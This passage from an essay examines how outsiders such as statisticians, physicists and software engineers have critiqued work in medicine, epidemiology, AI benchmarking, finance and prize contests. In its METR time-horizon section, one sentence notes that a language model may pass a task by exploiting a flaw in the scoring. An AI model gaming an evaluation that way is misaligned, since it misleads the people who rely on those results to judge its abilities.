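The data on how often cot death recurs in a family are hard to interpret. *Recurrence*, a survey of the research for Australia's Folbigg Inquiry into a mother's convictions, includes a Norwegian study that found a risk of 5.6 per 1,000 after one cot death, compared with 1.3 per 1,000 normally. A British study in 2005 found roughly a sixfold increase, but critics re-examined the deaths it had classed as natural and judged only 43 per cent of them probably natural, with another 43 per cent undetermined. Medical Xpress (2020) reported a rate of nearly 4 per 1,000 in UK families that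 had already lost a baby this way, more than ten times the general rate.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect for a family like the Clarks. Parents who have lost one baby are more likely than other parents to smoke or to be poor, and those risks usually remain when the next child is born. Modelling cited in the Australian survey suggests that a second death is very unlikely in families without the known risk factors. So the Society was probably right about the direction of Meadow's error, but the size of the error for this family is uncertain.

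The statisticians' criticism removed a bad reason for believing Clark guilty, but it did not by itself free her. Her first appeal failed in 2000. Her husband later found hospital records of tests for bacteria that the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed, and the results suggested that Harry might have died of an infection. The Court of Appeal overturned the convictions in 2003, after an appeal based mainly on those tests. According to a case summary from LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the statistical evidence would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal.

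In its *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), the Royal Statistical Society asked that only qualified statisticians present statistical evidence in court. This rule would have kept Meadow's figure from the jury, but the argument over murder rates suggests that the statistician should work with a paediatrician.

### Rebuilding a cancer test from its data

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported in *Nature Medicine* that they could use the activity of a tumour's genes to predict which chemotherapy drug would work on it. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two of the centre's biostatisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, for help.

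The Duke team started with laboratory cancer cells, some sensitive to a drug and some resistant. They looked for the genes whose activity best separated the two groups, then used those genes to classify patients' tumours. Baggerly and Coombes ran the same software on the public data and compared their lists of genes with the published ones. For several drugs, they could match the lists only by moving every entry by one row, an error someone can make by overlooking a header line in a spreadsheet. Some samples appeared more than once. In some of the data, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed, so a test based on them could steer patients towards the drugs least likely to help.

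Baggerly estimated that they spent well over a thousand hours on the work. They published their first objections in 2007, but the Duke researchers insisted that the method worked, and Duke began clinical trials that used it to choose patients' treatment. In September 2009 the pair published a full reconstruction in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*. Duke suspended the trials and called in outside reviewers, but didn't give them the pair's latest objections. It restarted the trials early in 2010.

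That July, the newsletter *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar. Duke suspended the trials again and later closed them, and *Nature Medicine* retracted the paper in January 2011. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had falsified data. Duke had acted faster on the false scholarship claim than on three years of correct statistical criticism, perhaps because administrators could check the scholarship more easily.

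Baggerly and Coombes analysed gene data at a cancer hospital every day, so they were not complete outsiders. A statistician who had never handled such data could have checked the paper's arithmetic but might not have noticed that a list of genes was off by one row. Their reconstruction showed that the published results did not follow from the data, but it could not establish whether anyone had cheated or whether some other gene test might guide chemotherapy.

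### An impossible average

The GRIM test, devised by the researchers Nick Brown and James Heathers, is much quicker. It checks whether a reported average is possible given the number of people who contributed to it. Suppose 28 people each give a whole-number answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. Their answers must add up to a whole number, but 5.19 × 28 is 145.32. The nearest totals give

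145 ÷ 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18
146 ÷ 28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

No set of 28 answers can produce 5.19.

With 28 people, an average can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so the test would catch about 72 per cent of averages typed at random. With 100 people or more, it catches none. Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and could test 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible mean. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

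The arithmetic is certain, but the person using it has to know how the researchers collected the answers. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the remaining answers could add up to 140, and 140 ÷ 27 rounds to 5.19. If the researchers averaged each person's answers to four questions, there are 112 answers and 5.19 is possible again. A failed test is therefore a good reason to ask for the data, but weak evidence of fraud.

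Brown applied the test to the work of Brian Wansink, a well-known Cornell researcher on eating habits. In 2016 Wansink wrote a blog post praising a visiting researcher who had drawn several papers from a failed study of a pizza buffet. Brown, Tim van der Zee and Jordan Anaya checked four of these papers with GRIM and similar methods and reported about 150 inconsistencies, without seeing the data. Wansink denied fraud. Cornell found in 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and he resigned. Journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers.

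Wansink's critics didn't need to know much about eating, but they also didn't show that his conclusions were false. One of his papers claimed that men eat more pizza when they eat with women, and that may well be true.

### The Santa Clara antibody study

Methodologists are in a weaker position when they make their own claims about the world. John Ioannidis of Stanford University is famous for arguing that most published research findings are false. In April 2020 he was part of a team that tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty tested positive, or 1.5 per cent. After adjusting for the county's population and for errors in the test, the team estimated that between 2.5 and 4.2 per cent of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. If that was right, the virus was far less deadly than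 many people feared.

The estimate depended on how often the test gives a positive result to someone who has never had the virus. In samples known to be free of it, the test had been wrong 2 times in 401, or 0.5 per cent. With so few samples, the true rate could easily have been as high as 1.8 per cent. A rate of 1.5 per cent would produce 50 positives among 3,330 people even if nobody had been infected. The usual correction is

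true share infected = (share positive − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

where sensitivity is the share of infected people whom the test detects. If sensitivity is 83 per cent, a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent gives an infected share of about 1.2 per cent among the volunteers, and a rate of 1.5 per cent gives zero.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, raised this objection on his blog within days and wrote that the authors owed the public an apology. He said their stated uncertainty was too small for their data, but he didn't say their conclusion was wrong. Other critics worried that recruiting through Facebook advertisements might have attracted more people who suspected they had been ill.

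The authors revised the paper two weeks later. They now had 3,324 virus-free samples with 16 false positives, which gave the same rate of 0.5 per cent but with much more precision. Their estimate for the county became 2.8 per cent, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.7 per cent, and they maintained that far more people had been infected than had been officially counted. This was a serious reply, because if the true false-positive rate was no more than about 0.8 per cent, false positives would explain at most about 26 of the 50 positives.

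Gelman and his colleague Bob Carpenter answered that the new samples came from 13 separate sets with very different results. One set of 1,102 samples had no false positives, while another of 150 had four. If the false positive rate varies that much between sets, pooling them understates the uncertainty about it. A statistician can show that the variation matters, but deciding which set most resembles the volunteers' blood takes someone who knows antibody tests.

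Fiona Havers and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention soon provided an imperfect outside check. They tested blood left over from routine laboratory work in ten areas, though patients who need blood tests aren't a random sample either. For the San Francisco Bay Area in late April, they estimated that 1.0 per cent of people had antibodies, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.4 per cent. Across the ten areas, they estimated 6 to 24 times as many infections as reported cases. So the Stanford team was right that most infections had gone uncounted, but their original multiple of 50 to 85 looks too high.

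Gelman could make his case from the study's own numbers, and he needed to find only one weak step. The study's estimate depended on a reliable test, a representative sample and a sound adjustment. Ioannidis had an excellent record of finding such weaknesses in other people's studies, but that is not the same as a record of measuring infections correctly.

### Benchmarks for language models

Researchers compare AI systems mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already found that an error called *leakage* was common in a related area, the use of machine learning in other sciences. Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into the training of a model, which makes the model look better than it is. For example, researchers may fill in missing values using the whole data set before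 setting part of it aside for the test. In a 2023 paper, Kapoor and Narayanan listed 17 fields in which leakage had affected a total of 294 papers. They also re-examined studies that claimed complex models predicted civil wars better than older statistical methods, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

Their skill transferred because every field trained models on some data and tested them on the rest. They still needed some knowledge of each field. For example, to judge whether economic data counted as a leak in a forecast of civil war, they had to know whether it would have been available before the fighting began.

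Leakage is harder to find in language models, which learn from huge amounts of text that may include the benchmark questions. Companies rarely publish that text. An outside statistician can compare a model's scores on old and new questions, but lower scores on the new ones might also mean that those questions are harder.

A benchmark with no leaks can still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks for *construct validity*, psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Many of the benchmarks were meant to test something whose definition is disputed, such as reasoning. Only 16 per cent came with a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty for comparing models.

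A statistician can identify missing uncertainty estimates without knowing anything about AI. If one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 75, the formula from the heart-drug example gives the difference a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points, treating the two sets of answers as independent, so the five-point lead could easily be luck. Comparing the models question by question may reduce the uncertainty, but this requires the individual answers.

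Only someone who knows how the models behave can spot other faults. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a language model can solve the same problem with large numbers, where language models have often made mistakes. A statistician might never think to vary the size of the numbers, since a person who understands the method can use a calculator for larger ones.

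METR's time horizons depend on both kinds of knowledge. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance of success. When the horizon is near the limit of the available tasks, small changes in the results can move it a lot. If a model completes 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 60 per cent of eight-hour tasks, a standard logistic curve through those two points puts its horizon at 10.7 hours. If there were 20 eight-hour tasks, one more success would raise the 60 per cent to 65 and the horizon to 14 hours.

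In March 2026 METR published a note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, on how much its estimates depend on such statistical choices. A correction that month lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. That is a large error for anyone who quotes a single model's horizon, but it matters less for the trend. If horizons double every four months, a 20 per cent reduction is equivalent to less than six weeks of progress.

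A better curve can't show whether the tasks were suitable. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testing software stopped it from using a tool, and it may pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. To tell these apart, someone has to read the records of what the model did and know what competent work on that task looks like.

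## Physicists and mathematical modellers in epidemiology, economics and finance

Physicists and applied mathematicians who change fields usually bring a model and use it to produce new figures, whereas critics such as Gelman and Baggerly worked mostly with figures that the target field had already produced. The modellers' work depends on more similarities between the old field and the new one than the critics' does, because one wrong assumption in a model can make its results wrong.

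Robert May did this well. He wrote his doctoral thesis on superconductivity and turned to ecology about ten years later. In the late 1970s he began working on infectious disease with Roy Anderson, a zoologist whose thesis was about parasitic worms in a freshwater fish. They had published together for more than a decade when their textbook, *Infectious Diseases of Humans*, appeared in 1991, and modellers still build on it.

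Epidemiology already had some mathematics by then. Anderson McKendrick, a Scottish army doctor and amateur mathematician, had published the basic model in 1927 with the chemist William Kermack. May and Anderson's main contribution was to connect such models with data on real diseases.

### The SIR model and what it leaves out

In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, people who recover can't catch the disease again. If S, I and R are the shares of the population in each group, then

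dS/dt = −βSI
dI/dt = βSI − γI
dR/dt = γI

where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and γ is the rate at which they recover. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible.

Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −R0·S, so S shrinks exponentially as R grows. When the epidemic is over, nobody is infected, and the share of people who ever caught the disease, z, satisfies

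z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

Because z appears on both sides, this is easiest to solve by trial. At R0 = 2.5, a guess of 0.90 on the right gives 0.895 on the left. Putting 0.895 back in gives 0.893, and further rounds stay at 0.893. So about 89 per cent of people are eventually infected if nothing changes.

But people stay at home when they hear that a disease is killing their neighbours. If they halve their contacts throughout the epidemic, R0 falls to 1.25 and the same equation predicts that 37 per cent will be infected. Modellers cannot work out from the mathematics alone how many contacts people will give up or for how long.

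The simple model also treats everyone as equally likely to meet everyone else. When May and Anderson studied HIV in the 1980s, they showed that its spread depends on m + σ²/m, where m is the average number of sexual partners and σ² is the variance, rather than on m alone. This is because people with many partners are both more likely to catch the virus and more likely to pass it on. Suppose 90 per cent of people have one partner a year and 10 per cent have eleven. The average is 2 and the variance is 9, so the virus spreads as if everyone had 6.5 partners. To use this formula, a modeller needs a survey of sexual behaviour and has to know how honestly people answer such surveys.

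Reporting delays cause another problem. If infections double every four days and a death enters the records 20 days after infection, the number of new infections per day will have grown 32-fold by the time the death is recorded. A modeller who treats today's deaths as a measure of today's infections will be badly wrong, even if her equations are good.

### Outsiders in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

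During the COVID-19 pandemic, many modellers worked on the same task, forecasting weekly deaths. In April 2020 Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which collected forecasts from universities, companies and private individuals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models on forecasts for one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks ending in October 2021.

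Their score, where lower is better, penalises ranges for being wide and for missing the actual number. A forecaster who gives 40 to 60 deaths as her 50 per cent interval scores 20 for its width. If 30 people die, she scores another 40 for missing by 10. The researchers compared each model's error with that of a baseline whose central forecast was always the latest week's number of deaths.

Eighteen of the 28 models beat this baseline, including the Hub's ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts and had 39 per cent less error than the baseline. The ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, although it made the single best forecast less often than any other model.

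Cramer and colleagues didn't sort the teams by training, but the authors' affiliations give a rough idea of who they were. These are some of the results:

| Model | Who ran it | Error (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | The Hub, combining the other models | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | Computing and public-health researchers, University of Massachusetts | 0.63 |
| Karlen-pypm | A physicist, University of Victoria | 0.64 |
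| OliverWyman-Navigator | Management consultants | 0.72 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | A software consultant | 0.74 |
| IHME-SEIR | Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | 0.79 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | Epidemiologists at Johns Hopkins University and colleagues | 0.99 |
| UMich-RidgeTfReg | Physicists and public-health researchers, University of Michigan | 1.18 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Computer scientists | 1.37 |
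| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | Disease modellers, London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 3.17 |

Dean Karlen, who also works at Canada's particle accelerator centre, had the second-best individual model, and a software consultant beat several groups of professional epidemiologists. But other outsiders did worse than the baseline, so a technical background did not guarantee success. A respected group of specialists had the worst score, though a few very inaccurate forecasts can make this kind of average much worse.

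An affiliation can also hide relevant experience. The engineers at Johns Hopkins who scored 0.75 ran the best-known public dashboard of COVID-19 cases, so they knew the faults of the data better than almost anyone. And the comparison covers only teams that submitted forecasts in at least 47 of the 79 weeks, so it excludes outsiders who gave up after a month.

Predicting deaths a few weeks ahead is also one of the easier problems in epidemiology, because many of the people who will die are already ill. But most models still predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly allowed for changes in social distancing and similar behaviour. Across all the teams, the error was about 76 per cent larger in forecasts for four weeks ahead than in those for one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every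 state, the error at 20 weeks was roughly three to four times the error at one week.

So a good score on the Hub was a sound reason to believe a physicist's forecasts of next month's deaths, but much weaker evidence that the physicist could predict what would happen if schools reopened.

### Why a good fit predicted badly

For the first model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which the White House cited in spring 2020, researchers fitted a bell-shaped curve to recorded deaths instead of simulating infections. They used places where the epidemic had already peaked, such as Wuhan, to guide the curve's shape. In early April they forecast about 60,000 US deaths by August. The country passed that number before the end of April and had recorded more than 150,000 by early August.

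Suppose, for example, that a state records 100, 400, 800 and 800 deaths in four successive weeks. The weekly count is multiplied by 4, then 2, then 1. A bell curve fits all four counts exactly. On that curve the multiplier keeps halving, so the next three counts are 400, 100 and 12, and only about 510 more people die.

But if the lockdown only just brings the epidemic under control and deaths fall by 10 per cent a week, about 5,200 more people die over the next twelve weeks. This forecast fits the same four observations equally well. How quickly deaths fall depends on how far the lockdown reduces transmission, and the deaths before the peak contain almost no information about that. IHME's forecasters had assumed that deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen.

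IHME already worked in public health and was known for estimating how many people die of each disease around the world. It usually made these estimates from years of past records, and curve-fitting works better for that than for a new epidemic. In May the institute added a model of transmission. The version on the Hub, IHME-SEIR, had 21 per cent less error than the baseline, but its 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure only 59 per cent of the time.

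### The CovidSim dispute

Software engineers were a different kind of outsider. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which estimated that about 510,000 people in Britain would die of Covid-19 if nobody did anything to stop it. The figure came from a program now called CovidSim, which simulates individuals and their contacts at home, school and work. The UK locked down a week later. In April the team released a cleaned-up version of the code, which had grown over more than 13 years.

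Denim (2020) attacked the model's code on 6 May in *Code Review of Ferguson's Model*. "Sue Denim" is a pseudonym for someone who reported 30 years of writing software, including several at Google. Denim concluded, in a passage reprinted in Fuller Treacy Money's *Email of the day on the need for lockdowns*, that journals should retract every paper based on the code. Denim also wanted to end funding for academic epidemiology and leave the work to insurers.

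Eleven days later David Richards and Konstantin Boudnik of the software company WANdisco made a similar case in the *Sunday Telegraph*. *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts* (Boland and Zolfagharifard, 2020) reported their criticisms alongside their article. Richards and Boudnik complained that one file had 15,000 lines, which makes it very hard to test its parts separately. They also said the program could give different results from the same starting values, and that it appeared to be based on an obsolete language, Fortran. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who reviewed the criticisms for *Communications of the ACM*, describes most of the code as conventional C.

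The most serious complaint was about differing results. These simulations use random numbers, so two runs should normally differ. But if both runs use the same seed to generate those numbers, the results should be identical, and sometimes they weren't. Researchers at Edinburgh had found a bug that changed the results when they reused a saved file, and the developers fixed it.

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then ran the released code independently. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, his numbers mostly differed from those in Report 9 by less than 5 per cent. Some of the difference arose because he averaged ten runs, whereas Ferguson's team had used only one. Relying on a single run was a weakness in the original work, but it mattered little. Eglen was checking only whether the results could be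 reproduced. As Chawla (2020) noted in *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts*, he did not review the simulation's scientific accuracy.

The critics could have tested their inference without running the program. Report 9 assumed that the virus kills about 0.9 per cent of the people it infects. The final-size equation gives 89 per cent infected at R0 = 2.5, and the UK has about 67 million people, so the expected number of deaths is

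0.89 × 67 million × 0.009 ≈ 540,000

This estimate is about 5 per cent above the Imperial figure and takes one line to calculate, instead of 15,000 lines of code. The Imperial figure depended on the reproduction number, the fatality rate and the assumption that nobody changed their behaviour, which Ferguson's team had called unlikely. A coding error large enough to overturn that figure would have made it clearly disagree with the simple estimate. The simple equation can't show what closing schools would achieve, so coding errors could have done more damage to that part of the work.

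Physicists contributed more by using the program. In *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), from the University of Edinburgh's school of physics and astronomy, reproduced the March predictions and found that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well if Ferguson's team had assumed a higher R0. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist, ran the program many times with different inputs, as climate modellers do. His average death toll under lockdown was twice the Imperial figure (University of Amsterdam, 2020). Both results suggest that the main weakness of Report 9 was its inputs and that the published figures may have been too low, whereas the engineers' allies had used the state of the code to argue that the lockdown was an overreaction.

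Professional epidemiologists also disagreed about the inputs. Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist who had been Anderson's doctoral student, wrote on the same page of the *Telegraph* that two extreme scenarios fitted the data. In one, the virus killed about 1 per cent of the people it infected, and fewer than 10 per cent of the population had been exposed to it by the time of the lockdown. In the other, it killed as few as 0.01 per cent, and more than half had been exposed. She was right that early death counts could not distinguish between the two, and she recommended antibody tests, the method used in the disputed Santa Clara study. But the UK had recorded more than 34,000 deaths by the day her article appeared, and a fatality rate of 0.01 per cent would have produced only 6,700 even if all 67 million people in the country had been infected. People in any field could do this calculation,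 and it gave them good reason to reject the lowest figure.

The engineers were qualified to say that Ferguson's team should have tested and published its code earlier. John Carmack, a video-game programmer, also improved the code by spending weeks cleaning it up, and he said that most of the bugs were in parts that weren't in use. But skill with software didn't qualify anyone to conclude that the epidemic would be mild.

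### Physicists in economics and finance

Markets attract physicists because they produce enormous amounts of data. In the 1990s some of these physicists began to call their work *econophysics*. Their best-supported finding is that the chance of a price move larger than x falls roughly as 1/x³, so a move of more than 6 standard deviations is only about eight times rarer than one of more than 3. The physicist Eugene Stanley and his colleagues at Boston University found this by examining millions of records of US share prices. Many textbook models had assumed that changes in the logarithm of a price follow the normal distribution, which would make the larger move about 1.4 million times rarer.

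Heavy tails mean that extreme price changes happen more often than the normal distribution predicts, and anyone with the price records can check this. A risk manager who relies on the normal distribution will treat a crash as practically impossible. Before the physicists noticed heavy tails, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had reported them in cotton prices in 1963, and economists had been arguing about them ever since.

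In *Worrying Trends in Econophysics* (2006), the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod complained that econophysicists ignored such work, resisted rigorous statistics, expected to find universal laws throughout the economy, and used unsuitable theoretical models. *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011), a work of econophysics, quotes these complaints and rejects them. It answers the complaint about statistics by saying that a theory that needs statistics to prove it isn't good enough.

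That reply rather supports the complaint. Econophysicists often identified a power law, such as 1/x³, by plotting data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line, but other distributions can look nearly straight over the same range. In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, who all had training in physics, applied proper tests to 24 data sets that people had described as following power laws, and found that only some of them passed.

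The complaint about theory is an example of a missing shared structure. When two gas molecules collide, they exchange energy, but their total energy stays the same. Some econophysicists modelled people the same way, with pairs meeting at random and dividing their combined money. The resulting distribution looks somewhat like the distribution of incomes among most people. But a baker who turns £1 of flour into £3 of bread has created income that nobody had before. Gallegati and his colleagues accepted that a fixed total might roughly describe hunter-gatherers, but argued that a model with exchange and no production can't explain where incomes come from in an industrial economy.

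Emanuel Derman was a particle physicist before he joined Goldman Sachs in 1985 and spent years building models there. In his memoir *My Life as a Quant*, he argues that methods from physics work in finance mainly for working out the price of one thing from the known prices of others (relative value).

Suppose a share costs £100 today and will be worth either £120 or £90 next month. An option gives its owner the right to buy the share next month for £100, so it will be worth either £20 or nothing. Ignoring interest, a trader can get the same result by borrowing £60 and buying two-thirds of a share for £66.67. If the price rises, her holding is worth £80 and she has £20 left after repaying the loan. If the price falls, it is worth £60 and she has nothing left. She needs £6.67 of her own money to do this, so the option should cost £6.67 too.

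Someone pricing an option doesn't have to estimate the chance that the share will rise, so an optimist and a pessimist about the share should agree on the option's price. To predict the share price, they would need to know what other people will think the company is worth, and those people may change their minds once they hear the prediction. Derman contrasts this with physics, where the laws stay the same while physicists study them.

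Pricing depends partly on the assumption that a trader's own purchases don't move the market. That assumption may be harmless for one trader, but thousands of banks using the same method can move prices together.

### Banks as an ecosystem

May took up that problem late in his career with Andrew Haldane, an economist at the Bank of England. Their paper *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) compares banks that lend to one another with species in a food web.

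The comparison began with May's work in 1972. He showed that a large random network of species becomes unstable once m·a² exceeds 1, where m is the average number of links per species and a is their average strength. With links of strength 0.3, the network is stable at an average of 11 links per species (m·a² = 0.99) but not at 12 (1.08). Ecologists had believed that ecosystems with more connections were more stable. Real food webs contain many links and survive, so ecologists began to look for structures that might protect them.

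In the banking model, each bank has loans to other banks, outside assets such as mortgages, and capital to absorb losses. Suppose a bank with £80 million of outside assets and £4 million of capital loses a tenth of those assets. The £8 million loss uses up its capital, so the bank fails, and the remaining £4 million falls on the banks that lent to it. With five equal lenders, each loses £0.8 million, and they all survive if they have £4 million of capital each. More connections make the loss smaller for each lender, but a larger shock would then bring down more banks at once.

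Haldane and May also considered banks that all hold the same assets. Suppose there are five banks and five unrelated types of asset, each type with a small chance of collapsing. If every bank spreads its money equally over all five types, each bank is much safer than if each had put all its money into a different type. But by Haldane and May's formula, all five banks are 5⁵/5!, or about 26, times as likely to fail together. They recommended that regulators encourage variety among banks and require more capital from the largest and best-connected ones. They compared these banks to "super-spreaders" of disease, a subject on which May and Anderson were authorities.

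The same issue of *Nature* carried an objection by Neil Johnson, a physicist who studies markets. *Proposing policy by analogy is risky* compares the model to a paper plane, which can help explain how aircraft fly but is no basis for building a full-sized one. Johnson warns that in models of this kind, a tiny change in the assumptions can make a stable system unstable. Banks can also change whom they deal with in an instant, which the standard models of food webs and epidemics don't cover. He calls for rigorous tests against financial data before anyone proposes a policy.

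Haldane and May's own article contains an example of what worries him. Extra connections spread out the loss from a bad loan. But when a frightened bank calls in its loans, the banks that owe it money tend to do the same, and the shock doesn't weaken as it spreads. So whether connections make the system safer depends on the kind of shock. This matters less for the advice about capital, because more capital helps against most shocks. Late in 2011 international regulators agreed to require extra capital from the largest and best-connected banks, but they had other reasons for doing so, so their decision doesn't test the model.

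Thomas Lux, one of the four economists who had criticised econophysics, defended the approach in *Network theory is sorely required*, printed beside Johnson's piece. He thought economists had studied individual banks so closely that they had little to say about the collapse of a whole system. But he called for data on how banks are actually connected and an account of how they choose their partners. Johnson agreed that these were missing, but the two differed over how much to conclude without them.

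### Time, collaborators and data that can refute a model

May worked on both epidemiology and banking, with a specialist as a partner in each field, and in both he was careful about what his equations left out. His results were much firmer in epidemiology. He and Anderson worked on it for over a decade and could compare their models with long records of diseases such as measles, which in many places returned every couple of years until vaccination. A model with the wrong contact patterns would predict outbreaks in the wrong years or among children of the wrong age.

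Karlen's score suggests that frequent data can make up for some missing experience, because someone who forecasts next week's deaths can see any error within days. Experienced forecasters can learn from such data too, as IHME did when it replaced its first approach within about two months, after its errors had become obvious.

Econophysicists made their most durable finding about price changes, where data arrive quickly. Their models of exchange could match the shape of an income distribution but get its cause wrong. Economists who knew about production noticed this sooner than more data of the same kind would have revealed it. A collaborator can catch such mistakes in banking too, but system-wide collapses are rare, and by the time another one tests Haldane and May's model, the banks will probably be connected differently.

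## InnoCentive's science contests: solutions from distant fields

Robert May worked with a specialist partner in each new field, but most early prizewinners on the website InnoCentive consulted nobody. They reported spending about 112 hours on a solution. The companies that paid the prizes chose the winners without knowing who they were or what they had studied.

The drug company Eli Lilly launched InnoCentive in June 2001. A company with a research problem it can't solve writes a two- or three-page description with help from InnoCentive's staff. The company states what a solution must achieve and sets a deadline and a prize. Anyone with internet access can register and send in an answer. The company's scientists judge the answers blind, and they can pay one person, several people or nobody. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) calls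 this method *broadcast search*.

Prize contests like InnoCentive's are much older than the internet. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea to within a stated margin of error. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock.

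### Who won

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems that 26 companies posted between 2001 and early 2005, with an average prize of about $30,000. In most cases the company's own scientists had already tried and failed, sometimes for years. Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 29.5 per cent, which is impressive given the earlier failures, although nobody has a comparable figure for ordinary laboratories. Success varied a lot by subject. Outsiders solved 22 of the 71 problems in chemical synthesis and five of the seven in biology, but none of the 11 in biochemistry.

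Very few of the people who heard about a problem went on to solve one:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Registered with InnoCentive by the end of the study | about 80,000 |
| Opened at least one full problem description | 14,659 |
| Submitted at least one solution | 993 |
| Won at least one prize | 59 |

The study's well-known figure of more than 12,000 scientists counts people who opened a problem description. The finding about distant fields rests on 320 replies, including 39 from winners, to a survey of those who submitted something. The survey asked each person whether the problem was inside their field of expertise (1), at its boundary (4) or outside it (7).

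People who rated the problem as further from their own field were more likely to have won. Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each extra point on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, though the coefficients in their model are more consistent with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the probability. The estimate is a little under twice its standard error. When they left out the 36 people who had worked in teams, the estimate shrank slightly and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11).

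The distances were also shorter than the usual summary of the study suggests. The average rating was 2.9, which is closer to "inside" than "outside". The paper's reported correlation between distance and winning implies that winners averaged about 3.3 and the others about 2.8. So a typical winner worked near the edge of their own field, and only some came from far away.

The winners weren't generalists either. About 65 per cent of the people in the survey had doctorates, and those who had listed fewer scientific interests when they registered were somewhat more likely to win. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier analysis of the same data, found the same pattern. Two of its four authors worked for InnoCentive. Of the 40 winners in that analysis, 72.5 per cent had built at least partly on an existing solution, their own or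 somebody else's, and more than half had made major changes to one. The losers had reused earlier work about as often.

The study's other well-known finding is that women did better than men. In the statistical model, being a woman raised the chance of winning by 23.4 per cent, which again seems to mean percentage points. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may see problems differently because the scientific establishment has often kept them at its margins. Another possibility is that only the most confident women entered, since women were 15.6 per cent of the people who opened a problem but 11.4 per cent of those who submitted a solution.

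The difference between women and men may be smaller than the model estimates. Only seven of the winners in the survey were women. In the full records, 9 of the 113 women who submitted a solution won a prize (8.0 per cent), compared with 50 of the 880 men (5.7 per cent). This gap of 2.3 points has a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be chance. The model adjusts for factors that the simple count ignores, such as hours of work, but I would not put much weight on a result that appears only after the adjustment.

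### The crystallographer and the toxicologists

During a drug study, one company's laboratory noticed a tissue abnormality and couldn't tell whether it meant the drug was toxic. According to Lakhani and colleagues, the company consulted leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm without success. It then posted the problem on InnoCentive, where a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved it within weeks. Crystallographers work out the structure of molecules from how their crystals scatter X-rays. She used methods common in her field and wouldn't normally have come across a toxicology problem.

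The paper doesn't identify the contest, but one problem it lists offered $5,000 for a new approach to explaining "paracrystalline arrays", crystal-like structures inside mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. If that was the contest, its subject may explain why a crystallographer recognised something the toxicologists had missed. Most people in the radiation experiment didn't think of using the earlier story without a hint, but InnoCentive doesn't need hints because it shows each problem to thousands of people and only one has to recognise it.

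In another contest, for a food-grade polymer that could carry and release an ingredient, four people won with four different mechanisms. They were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin. Each used an approach that was ordinary in their own line of work but new to the company.

### What the contests leave out

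These examples make it tempting to conclude that outsiders are better at solving problems than specialists, which the study can't show.

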